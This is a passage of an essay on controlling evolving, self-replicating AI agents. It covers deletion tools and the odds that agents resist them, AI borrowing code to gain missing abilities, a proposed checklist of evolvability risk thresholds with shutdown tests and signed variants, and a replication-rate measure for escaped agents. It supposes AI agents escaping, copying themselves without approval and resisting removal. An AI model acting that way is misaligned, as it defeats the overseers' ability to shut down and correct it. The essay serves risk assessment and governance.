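Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be absolute and complete. The example suggests that imperfect control can succeed if it comes early. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one resists the tool is about 10%. If none resists, the tool leaves about ten ordinary agents. A second use would probably delete these if it came before they multiplied.

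Combining tools also helps. If resistance to a second tool is equally rare and independent of resistance to the first, only one agent in 10 billion resists both, and a population of a million has about a 0.01% chance of containing one. If the tools are used one after the other, resistance to each can spread separately.

These calculations assume that resistance arises by chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a faster route. Bacteria can take resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and an evolving AI system might likewise work out which ability it lacks, then find and add the code for it. Such borrowing would make eradication harder, even if it also makes AI evolution less typically Darwinian, as Boudry and Friederich argue.

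Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, because makers of computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But *The Selfish Machine?* itself lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they copy themselves without mutating. Their history therefore mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. A parasite can also do enormous harm without exterminating its host, so a species' survival is not much comfort by itself.

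### Thresholds for evolvability

The distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions
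- how those parts vary, for example through rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- what selects among the versions, such as benchmarks, engagement, sales or success at evading controls
- what the system can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each version's ancestry and meet conditions before release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to run each variant in an isolated environment, keep independent logs of risky actions, pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance, and sign each variant so that they could revoke it later.

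The proposal improves on assessing only a model's capability, because a weak model that copies itself may be more dangerous than a strong one that cannot. Several of the conditions are easy to check, such as whether an agent can rent a server by itself. But Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds without giving any numbers. Many ordinary agents already keep memories, revise their skills and use a browser, so a yes-or-no checklist would flag a large share of the agents on the market. Signing and revoking variants also works poorly for open models, because someone who modifies a copy can leave out the signature check.

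One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies that each running copy starts without human approval. If it is 0.5, one escaped agent leads to an average of one further copy in total before its line dies out. If it is 0.9, the average total is nine. Above 1, the population can keep growing.

A threshold just below 1 would be too high, because the copies can change. Suppose each new copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change that lifts its rate above 1. The chance that such a change follows an escape is then about 0.1% at a rate of 0.5 and 0.9% at a rate of 0.9. The rate also depends on how many poorly protected computers an agent can reach, so a figure from a sealed laboratory could be far too low for the open internet.
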